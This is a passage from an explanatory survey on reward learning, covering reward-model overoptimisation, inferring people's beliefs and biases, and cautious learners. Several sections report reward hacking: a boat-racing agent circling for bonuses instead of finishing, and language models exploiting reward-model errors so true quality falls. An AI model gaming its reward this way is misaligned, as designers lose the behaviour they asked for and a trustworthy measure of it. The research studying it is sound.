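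Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed but unbounded. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have arbitrarily high inferred reward but are no better than the original. They call this outcome catastrophic, although in their theorem optimisation only fails to improve the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

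The theorem about heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. To test whether the danger was realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models from that period, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text sequences that the larger model would score unusually high. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these in 1 per cent of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 units of inferred reward.

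This is reassuring about heavy tails, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. The person who likes two spoonfuls of sugar shows why independence matters. The learner's error in that example is at most roughly the square of the number of spoonfuls, yet a penalty would help only if it happened to stop the system near the second spoonful.

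### Measurements on language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a system optimises a learned reward. Because human judgements were too expensive, they replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

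They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system itself. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised went on rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b·d)

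reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and more choice makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Independent random errors that follow a bell curve cannot produce the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those in the training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A penalty on divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this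 finding may depend on details of the training.

Their formula also suggests that if developers divide the optimisation into k rounds and collect fresh judgements for each, the final score should rise by b × d × log k, assuming a and b stay the same from round to round. Fresh judgements cover the answers the system has started to give, which the original comparisons did not.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as better, so the smaller models learned from perfectly consistent labels. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, for example when a rater approves of something that only looks right. They also did not expect their language models to be able to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable systems. *Goodhart's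 Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the same reversal and proposes a way to measure its size.

More recent work shows that a reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still be harmful to optimise. The best reward models now match annotated preferences 94 per cent of the time on one standard test and 84 per cent on another. But *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good answers.

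One question asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers because Wimbledon includes several competitions. A reward model scored the answer "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah" at −19.3, although both had won. It scored "Jack Sock", who had not won, at −18.8. Ranking Sock above Farah is an ordinary error that the usual tests could detect. But those tests mostly assume that one answer is better, so they would not penalise the 18-point gap between the two correct answers.

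Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can be oversensitive even if it always ranks better answers higher. Suppose answers are worth either 0 or 1, and the model adds an error between −0.5 and 0.5. Every good answer then outscores every bad one. But if all errors in that range are equally likely, 81 per cent of pairs of equally good answers get scores that differ by more than 0.1.

These differences matter because many training methods reward an answer for scoring above the average of a batch. Once every answer in the batch is good, the remaining differences in score are errors, and training rewards them. The errors depend consistently on the text, such as higher scores for a certain style, so the system can learn to exploit them. In a simulation, Viswanathan and colleagues combined a reward for following instructions with a secondary reward for style. The trained system overdid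 the style and became worse at following instructions. When they grouped similar scores and treated each group as a tie, the system kept following instructions. They also trained systems with several popular reward models and tested them on instruction following and mathematics. Grouping the scores was never significantly worse than using the originals and often much better, which supports the view that the small differences were harmful.

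### Is there a true reward to lose?

These results all compare the inferred reward with a true one. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of Alignment Forum posts, Steiner objects that people have no single set of true values. A person is a physical system, and an observer who describes that system as wanting things has to decide where the person begins and ends, what counts as a mistake, and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Two observers can agree on everything a reluctant addict does and still disagree about whether the addict wants the drug.

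If that is right, there are no true values for a learner to miss. Steiner therefore restates Goodhart's law as a relation between interpretations. Making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of what people want is often bad according to others. For example, someone who likes both dancing and the taste of sugar would not want a machine to keep them at home eating sugar for ever, even though this would fit one accurate description of their tastes.

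One can reply that the original argument does not depend on true values existing. Optimising a proxy can fail even if they exist, and if they do not, the problem is at least as hard. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that the danger is an illusion, but Steiner does not claim that. He objects that a search for the one correct reward function has no solution, so the usual framing makes the problem look hopeless and gives little guidance about what to build.

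Many failures are failures however one interprets people. Steiner discusses a system that OpenAI trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It drove in circles to collect the same three bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Any reasonable account of what the designers wanted includes finishing the race. Likewise, the learner at the pond was wrong about how often the bank gives way, which is a fact about the bank and doesn't depend on how one interprets people.

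The theorem about omitted attributes also holds, because its proof requires a utility function that meets certain conditions but does not require that function to be the only correct one. If a system optimises one interpretation of someone's wishes, the theorem applies to every other interpretation that meets the conditions and values something the first leaves out. Neth adds that the framework does not need a unique utility function, because rescaling utility leaves compactness unchanged.

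No single figure can measure regret when reasonable interpretations of a person's preferences conflict. If a machine makes it harder for Bob, the long-term smoker, to buy cigarettes, it has frustrated his wishes on one interpretation and helped him to fulfil them on another.

The objection also affects how a learner should handle its uncertainty. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate an unfamiliar meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so a system that maximises the average will serve this meal instead of one that all ten models rate at 8. Averaging is right if exactly one model is true and nobody knows which, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. Steiner argues that if all ten are merely reasonable ways of describing the same person, the system should give more weight to the pessimistic ones and prefer situations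 where the models roughly agree.

That advice has limits, since new technology may create situations in which no option is familiar. Someone also has to decide which interpretations count as reasonable. Steiner answers that a machine should learn how people want to be interpreted, including which of their desires they endorse, but he describes this as full of unsolved problems. The machine would also have to infer these preferences from what people say and do, so a wrong model of people could distort them too.

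## Learning the person's beliefs and biases along with the reward

At the pond, the learner inferred a penalty of 80 units instead of 20 because it was wrong about how likely the walker thought a fall was. It could avoid this error by estimating that probability from the walker's other choices, in situations where it already knows what the walker wants.

Suppose the walker sometimes delivers parcels, wearing full waterproofs. On those trips a fall costs them nothing except a fine of 30 units for a wet parcel, and the learner knows about the fine. The walker takes the detour on 98 per cent of these trips, which corresponds to a gap of 4 units. If p is the chance of falling in as the walker believes it, then

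p × 30 − 2 = 4

and p is 0.2. The learner can now go back to the ordinary walks, replace its own 0.05 with 0.2 and get the correct penalty of 20.

The learner does have to be right about the parcel trips. If a wet parcel also causes the walker embarrassment worth another 10 units, the gap on those trips is really 6. The learner then infers a p of about 0.27 and a penalty of 15 for an ordinary fall.

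### Fitting beliefs to tasks with known goals

In 2018, Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The learner watches a person work on several tasks whose rewards it knows. Each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, but all the tasks share one set of believed dynamics, T. The values have to follow from the beliefs, so the discrepancy

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a)·(Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′))

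should be zero for every state and action. The learner looks for the T and the Qᵢ that minimise

−Σ ln P(a | s, Qᵢ) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where P is the Boltzmann formula. The first sum runs over the actions the person took, and it is small when the model makes those actions probable. The second sum penalises values that don't follow from the beliefs, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. When the person moves on to a task with an unknown goal, the learner runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with T in place of the real dynamics.

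Knowing the goal of a single task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because the learner can infer that they expect every action to lead straight to that goal. To rule out such answers, Reddy and colleagues assume that the same beliefs lie behind the person's behaviour on several tasks with different goals, and that the person expects each action to have an effect that some action really has. For example, someone who presses "left" may expect to move down, but not to jump across the grid. The method also requires the person's beliefs to stay the same throughout, so it suits someone who has practised with a system and still finds it awkward.

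On the 49-square grid with scrambled buttons, the simulated users gave 1,000 demonstrations for each known target, and the learner inferred their beliefs more accurately as the number of known targets grew. Restricting the beliefs to real effects could help when a user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but it had mixed results when the confusion varied across the grid. In another simulation, the user kept overshooting the target because they pressed arrow keys as if the keys set an object's speed, when the keys set its acceleration. The learner correctly inferred the user's belief that the object had no inertia.

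The Lunar Lander players' known tasks were to land at nine sites, with five attempts at each. The learner compared 100 versions of the game's physics to find the one in which the players' actions made the most sense. Each person then played 45 games with help based on that version and 45 without. With help, their average rating for whether the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.8 to 5.3 out of 7, and their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84.

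The same help would presumably suit players who simply had slow reactions, so its success doesn't show that these players believed the game followed the inferred physics.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

It would be more convenient to infer beliefs and rewards together, without known goals. Reddy and colleagues tried this on the grid with a variant of Herman and colleagues' method. The variant did better than chance but much worse than the method that used known goals.

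Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

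Three combinations of planner and reward function fit any behaviour at all:

| How the person plans | Reward function | What a machine acting on it would aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: always takes the best action | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person's present behaviour, exactly as it is |
| Anti-rationally: always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except the person's present behaviour |
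| Indifferently: acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

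The usual answer to theorems of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour also generate it, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The programs for the three pairs in the table are each only a few lines longer than that, so these pairs are among the simplest explanations available.

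Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a program models a person as wanting to stay dry, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives someone who wants to be wet but plans backwards, and so acts the same way. The reversal lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs.

The remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three in the table, mainly because such an explanation has to include a lot of detail about how people go wrong. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that reproduces this needs a separate number for the strength of the effect on each product.

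If the conjecture is right, a learner that prefers simplicity will favour the wrong answers. With a prior that halves for every extra bit of program, an explanation 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. Data never change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the conjecture is wrong, the learner still can't tell someone who wants to stay dry from someone who wants to be wet. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the approach work.

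The theorem's ambiguity matters in practice, even though nobody would seriously propose that people plan backwards, because it also arises between two explanations that researchers do take seriously. When the canteen regular picks A on 88 days in 100, one explanation is that the 12 choices of B are slips. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula for a person who never slips, by assuming that the value of each option varies from day to day for reasons that the person knows and the observer doesn't.

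Suppose a machine offers to choose lunch for the regular and always serves A, and that B is worth zero on average. If the regular chose B by mistake, the lunches they chose were worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 units on average, and the machine raises that to 2. If they had a good reason for each choice, those lunches were worth ln(e² + 1) ≈ 2.13 on average, and the machine lowers that to 2. Both explanations predict the same frequencies of A and B, so we can't tell from the regular's choices whether the machine is helping, however many we observe.

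### Learning biases from simulated people

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether modest extra assumptions are enough in practice. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A learner that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

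Instead of choosing a bias in advance, they trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption, because people may well have different habits for different kinds of task. By itself it isn't enough, since someone could plan backwards on every task. Each of their two algorithms therefore adds something:

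- Algorithm 1 knows the person's reward function for some tasks. It trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and looks for the rewards that explain the behaviour on the others.
- Algorithm 2 knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

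The researchers simulated twelve people finding their way around 14×14 grids. One planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, and one of these foresaw their own temptations and took a longer route to avoid them. A fourth looked only a few steps ahead, a fifth was overconfident about where their moves would lead, and a sixth was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the true reward a perfect planner earns by acting on the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible.

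| Method | Six people without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning, with no learned bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a person's bias helps somewhat, but that replacing an exact planner with a network loses far more than this gains. Their results support that conclusion only for simulated people without noise. For noisy ones, exact planning did much worse than either bias-learning algorithm, and real people are surely noisy. The results therefore seem more favourable to learning biases than the researchers' summary suggests, although the people were simulated and the tasks simple.

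The initial training on optimal behaviour was essential. Without it, Algorithm 2 averaged 3 per cent. Yet after learning from the optimal person, that version predicted 72 per cent of their moves on grids with rearranged walls, more than any other method. Exact planning, whose inferred reward was nearly perfect for the same person, predicted only 26 per cent. Individual moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good. As the theorem would lead one to expect, nothing in the behaviour favoured the right division between planner and reward, so the network found another that predicted well but was useless as a guide to what the person wanted.

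A later method does better on the same grids by inferring reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on tasks where both the behaviour and the reward are known. The network came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person. In a robotics simulation, it also learned from gestures that pointed towards where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

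Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method does as well as the behaviour allows, under technical conditions, the important one being that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. When the simulated demonstrator circled the wrong spot, the robot closed 78 per cent of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 2 per cent after 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. If the labelled states missed places where the robot might later go, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit.

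### Where the extra information comes from

In all these simulations, the researchers knew the true rewards because they had written them. With real people, researchers have to find out the rewards on the "known" tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this as a reason for using simulated people. If they had asked volunteers to report their reward functions, they would have had to assume how biases affect the reports, and they would not have noticed if they had assumed wrongly.

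The same problem arises if the learner asks people what they want, because answering is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against their own preferences would say the opposite of what they wanted. Answers can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's accounts of their own values. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

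Some statements are still more reliable than others. A Lunar Lander player who has read the rules and says they are trying to land between the flags almost certainly is. The same player's answer about how much sleep a deadline is worth to them would be much less reliable. Known goals therefore work best for small, well-defined tasks, and the learner then has to assume that people have the same beliefs and biases in the larger decisions of their lives.

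Another hope is that people share most of their biases, so a learner can study many people at once. The Lunar Lander experiment offers some support. Each player received help based on a model fitted to earlier players, and a model later fitted to that player's own games came out the same. But the researchers could fit those models only because they knew the goal. If everyone shares a planner, everyone could also share the backwards one, so studying more people doesn't show whether the learner has their preferences reversed.

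Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must already share such assumptions. But a 1984 study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a machine that adopted one culture's assumptions could misjudge people from another.

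They illustrate one possible assumption with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but her action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, one could look inside to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This assumes that the parts of the program do what their labels suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

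The theorem shows that learning requires some assumptions, but not that they must be detailed. Shah and colleagues' second algorithm needed only a rough assumption that people are nearly optimal. Chan and colleagues find that a learner that assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength can still infer rewards better than one that assumes Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging because it is easier to establish that people are short-sighted than to measure how short-sighted each person is.

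### Beliefs that change, and learners that intervene

Recent methods relax some of these assumptions but add others. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay fixed, which excludes anyone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows people's behaviour to change as they learn, but requires an assumption about how they learn. This assumption is weaker than those in earlier work on assisting such people, which treated them as noisily optimal or as choosing greedily based on what they had learned so far.

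People may also neglect things they care about when they demonstrate a task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot draws the person's attention to the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. It gives the early and later demonstrations separate rationality parameters, so it can infer that a feature matters to someone who ignored it at first. The method assumes that only the person's attention changes between the two sets, not their reward function. If a question about a laptop makes someone briefly more careful of it than usual, the robot will overestimate how much they care about it. The researchers also chose the rationality parameters using simulated feedback, which may not match how real people respond.

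*MA-UITD* (2026) infers the separate rewards of several individuals from records of their social behaviour. It first estimates from the behaviour what each individual expects to happen, then infers the rewards by treating those estimates as correct. It therefore relies on the estimates being close to the individuals' real expectations. Inferring expectations and rewards together remains future work.

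If a learner can't tell a bias from a preference by watching, it may have to change something and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) takes this approach to biased users of AI systems. Some people learn more from good results than from bad ones, and an observer who only watches can't distinguish such a user from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards.

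In the pond example, an intervention can help even when the learner knows neither the walker's belief about the chance of falling in nor how much they dislike it. A believed chance of 0.2 with a penalty of 20 produces the same behaviour as a believed chance of 0.05 with a penalty of 80. If the village adds a fine of 10 units for falling in, the gap in favour of the detour rises from 2 to 4 under the first explanation, and the walker takes the detour 98 per cent of the time. Under the second, the gap rises only to 2.5, and they take it 92 per cent of the time. A few hundred walks would usually be enough to tell which explanation is right, provided that the fine matters to the walker as much as the learner thinks and doesn't also make them think the bank is more dangerous.

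## Noticing that the model does not fit, and acting cautiously

The fine for falling into the pond reveals the walker's beliefs only if the walker cares about the fine as much as the learner assumes. Every method of learning beliefs and biases depends on assumptions like this, and nobody can verify all of them in advance. Designers therefore need ways to detect failed assumptions, and learners that do little harm when a failure goes undetected.

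### Checking the fit

One way to check a fitted model is to simulate behaviour from it and compare the results with the observed behaviour. For example, the learner that watched the pond and the stream together inferred a penalty of about 39 for falling in. Its model predicts 48 detours in 100 walks at the pond, but the real walker took 88. In many simulated sets of 100 walks, fewer than one set in a thousand has more than 65 detours.

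Simulation can catch errors that Bayes' rule misses, because Bayes' rule only compares the learner's hypotheses with one another. The learner that watched Alice put off task after task became certain that she acted at random. But a simulated Alice who has a 50 per cent chance of waiting each day does half her tasks on the first day and only one in 512 on the ninth, while the real Alice did them all on the ninth. Simulation works less well for the economist whom Heidhues and Strack describe. The economist's model is wrong about the person's bias but predicts the finishing days almost exactly, so a simulation would not reveal the error.

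A second check is to infer the reward separately in each environment and see whether the results agree. From 100 walks at each place, the learner infers a water penalty of 80 ± 12 at the pond and 20 ± 9 at the stream. If the walker dislikes water equally in both places, something in the model is wrong. But the disagreement alone doesn't identify the cause, because either survey could be wrong, or the walker might really mind the pond more.

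How well the model fits at the pond would not alone help to choose between surveys, because for any survey's estimate of the chance of falling in, some penalty will reproduce the 88 per cent. Viano and colleagues likewise point out that when rewards are fitted under different assumed dynamics, one cannot tell which reflects what the demonstrator wanted without knowing the demonstrator's environment.

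Freedman and colleagues recommend that a learner fall back on a safe default when it sees a choice that its model gives zero probability. This seldom happens under the Boltzmann formula, which gives every listed option some probability, so only an option missing from the list would trigger the fallback. A designer could instead set a threshold, such as one chance in 10,000, but a learner that watches a million choices would then fall back about a hundred times even if its model were perfect.

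A demonstrator's overall behaviour can also be impossible under the learner's dynamics even when each individual action is possible. Viano and colleagues give a condition for whether any policy under those dynamics could visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. If none could, the learner's environment must differ from the demonstrator's.

### Errors that pass every check

The learner at the pond can pass all three checks even with unlimited data on the walker's choices. Its simulated walks match the real ones because its errors in probability and penalty cancel. Both routes are on its list. The rewards it infers at the pond and the stream agree too if its probability for the stream is also a quarter of what the walker believes, because it then infers a penalty of 80 in both places.

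Counting falls would help if the survey is wrong about how often the bank gives way. In 1,000 walks, the walker takes the bank about 119 times. The survey predicts six falls, but there will be about 24 if the bank gives way one time in five. No penalty for falling in can explain the extra 18, so the learner would have to conclude that its survey is wrong.

In the other version, the survey is right and the walker overestimates the danger. There are about six falls, as the learner expects. Neither the walker's choices nor their consequences reveal this mistake. To find it, someone has to change the situation, as the village did with its fine, or bring in information from outside the record.

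### Learning less from a puzzling correction

Bobu and colleagues build a check into the learning process. When someone pushes their robot arm, the robot first estimates how efficiently the push changed the features it knows about. A person who wants the arm closer to the table will usually push it straight down. If the push is mostly sideways and lowers the arm only slightly, the person probably wanted something else.

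The estimate is a rationality parameter for that one push:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the push, ‖u*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push (seven for this arm, one for each joint), and λ sets how much effort matters. With λ = 1 and a push of strength 5, β̂ is about 3.5 if a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, and about 0.17 if a push of 2 would have been enough.

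To interpret these numbers, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of β̂ were typical when the robot had the relevant feature and when it lacked it. The robot can then work out a probability p that its features explain a new push, and it updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

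Setting p = 1 gives the standard rule. At p = 0.1 the robot learns roughly a tenth as much from the push, and at p = 0 it ignores the push.

The 2020 user study compared this rule with the standard one. Twelve people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. On those tasks, the new rule brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two rules showed no detectable difference, so the caution did not seem to make the robot perform worse. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the new rule.

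However, they did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push that it cannot interpret stops the robot from adding a new error but leaves the cup at the wrong angle.

For full demonstrations, the robot considers every combination of reward function and β. If every reward function fits only with a very low β, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant. This method sometimes raises false alarms. When the researchers asked people to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the reward was highest for moving it down to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked irrational even though the robot had the right feature, but the robot inferred the correct weights from all 12 demonstrations.

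Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model, since both make people look irrational. It can also fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to explain the behaviour, as with the laptop. It would detect no problem at the pond, because a penalty of 80 makes the walker's choices look exactly as rational as the learner's model predicts.

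### Weakening every observation

A less selective approach reduces the influence of all the data. In a tempered posterior, the learner raises the probability of each observation to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(r | data) ∝ P(data | r)^η × P(r)

At η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen show why a value in between can help in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

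They simulated a learner that fits a curve to points on a graph. The correct curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were scattered around that line, and the rest lay exactly on it, all in one place. The learner wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. As the data grew, it came to favour more and more complicated curves, even though the flat line was the best of its hypotheses. This is surprising because one would expect the points exactly on the line to make the learner's job easier.

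This happens because an average over many complicated curves can predict the data better than any single curve can, as measured by the logarithmic score that Bayes' rule uses. The mixture's good predictions therefore keep the probability of bad curves high. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, a method that chooses η by checking how well the learner would have predicted each data point from the ones before it. In one example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve was close to the flat line. They caution that further study is needed to tell whether the same thing happens with real data.

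Tempering helps a learner reach the best-fitting hypothesis when ordinary updating would not, but it does not change which hypothesis fits best. In the pond example, the best fit is still a penalty of 80. With η = 0.4, 100 walks count as 40, so the interval widens from 80 ± 12 to 80 ± 19. After 10,000 walks, it narrows to 80 ± 1.9.

To keep the true penalty of 20 inside the interval, the learner would need η to be about 0.04 after 100 walks and 0.0004 after 10,000, which amounts to learning nothing after the first few walks. Nothing would lead SafeBayes to set η that low, because it lowers η when the posterior fails to settle normally, and at the pond the posterior settles normally around the wrong number.

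### Treating a stated reward as evidence

If the learner cannot detect its error, it may still be able to avoid acting on it in unfamiliar situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a designer who writes a reward function by hand and forgets something. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. It proceeds as follows:

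1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimised the stated reward.
2. It considers many candidates for the true reward and asks how good that behaviour would be under each. It assumes that the designer chose the stated reward with probability proportional to exp(β × true reward earned in training).
3. It applies Bayes' rule. Candidates that differ only in things absent from the training environment all explain the stated reward equally well, so the evidence does not separate them.
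4. In a new environment, it draws a sample of candidates and picks the path whose worst score under any of them is highest.

For example, suppose a designer rewards reaching a target with 20 units and subtracts 1 for each step, but never thinks about lava because there is none where the robot trains. In the new environment, a direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, while a route around the lava takes nine. The robot has no evidence about lava, so it considers values of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing it equally likely.

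Lava is worth nothing on average, so the direct route has an expected score of 15, and the route round the lava scores 11. A robot that maximised its expected reward would therefore cross the lava, even though it knew nothing about lava and was aware of that. A cautious robot plans for the worst case, in which the direct route scores only 5, so it goes round.

The 2017 experiments used small grid worlds, with dirt and grass in training and lava covering 5 per cent of the test worlds. When the robot could identify each kind of terrain directly, the method reliably kept it out of the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers, with no feature for lava. The method still worked nearly as well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers.

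It did much worse when the designer first trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target. That program had to give lava one of the three labels, and was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the new environment, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The stated reward relied on the first sensor, but the training environment gave no reason to trust it over the second. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as a target.

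Planning for the worst case also requires choosing a point of comparison to count as zero under each candidate reward. Adding the same amount to every option's score under one candidate doesn't change which option is best on average, but it can change which is best in the worst case. The researchers got the best results by comparing each path with the robot's typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right comparison to depend on the situation.

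A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably could not represent what the designer wanted. They also assume that the designer's mistakes are random, but real designers probably make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly.

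The method also doesn't correct a wrong model of the training environment. Suppose a designer at the pond adjusts the penalty for falling in until a robot with the wrong survey takes the detour. The robot infers from 0.05 × c > 2 that the true penalty c is probably above 40, which makes the correct value of 20 look unlikely. If it then acts cautiously at the stream by planning for the worst of these penalties, it takes the detour and loses 5 units, when crossing directly would lose only 2 on average.

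### A game against the dynamics

Viano and colleagues (2020) are cautious about the dynamics instead. They want a learner that performs well even when its actions have different consequences from the demonstrator's, so they treat learning as a game. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did, while an opponent alters the dynamics, within limits, to make this as hard as possible. The method adjusts the inferred reward until the visit frequencies match.

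A number α limits the opponent's influence. At each step, the learner's own dynamics apply with probability α, and otherwise the opponent decides what happens. At α = 0.9, the opponent controls one step in ten on average. In practice, the opponent can take over the learner's actions with probability 1 − α instead of changing the environment's dynamics. The learner can then train in its own environment without a simulator for every possible alternative. In simulations, this version performed more stably than standard inverse reinforcement learning when the dynamics differed.

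This can help in a simplified version of the pond example, where the opponent can interfere only on the bank and the worst it can do is push the walker in. If the opponent controls about 16 per cent of bank walks, the learner's assumed chance of falling in rises from 0.05 to 0.2, which matches the walker's belief. The learner then infers the correct penalty of 20.

Suppose that the real chance is 0.2 and the walker believes it is only 0.05. A standard learner, which assumes that the walker knows the real chance, infers a penalty of 5. With the same opponent, the learner assumes a chance of about 0.33 and infers a penalty of about 3, which is even further from the truth. The game protects against mismatches that resemble what a hostile opponent would do, but people's false beliefs are often optimistic.

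Choosing α is also difficult. An opponent that is too weak excludes the demonstrator's real dynamics, while one that is too strong makes the learner prepare for disasters that never happen. Finding the right value requires knowing how different the two environments are.

### Asking about what the teacher neglected

A cautious learner loses some reward whenever it avoids something harmless, and it could often prevent that loss by asking. But it has to know what to ask, and a learner that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask about it. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on keeping the coffee away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. A standard learner would conclude that the person does not care about people's safety.

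In October 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed removing that false confidence before the robot asks anything. The robot uses variation in the demonstrations to sort its features into those the teacher controlled well and those the teacher neglected. It then discards what it learned about the neglected features and keeps the rest.

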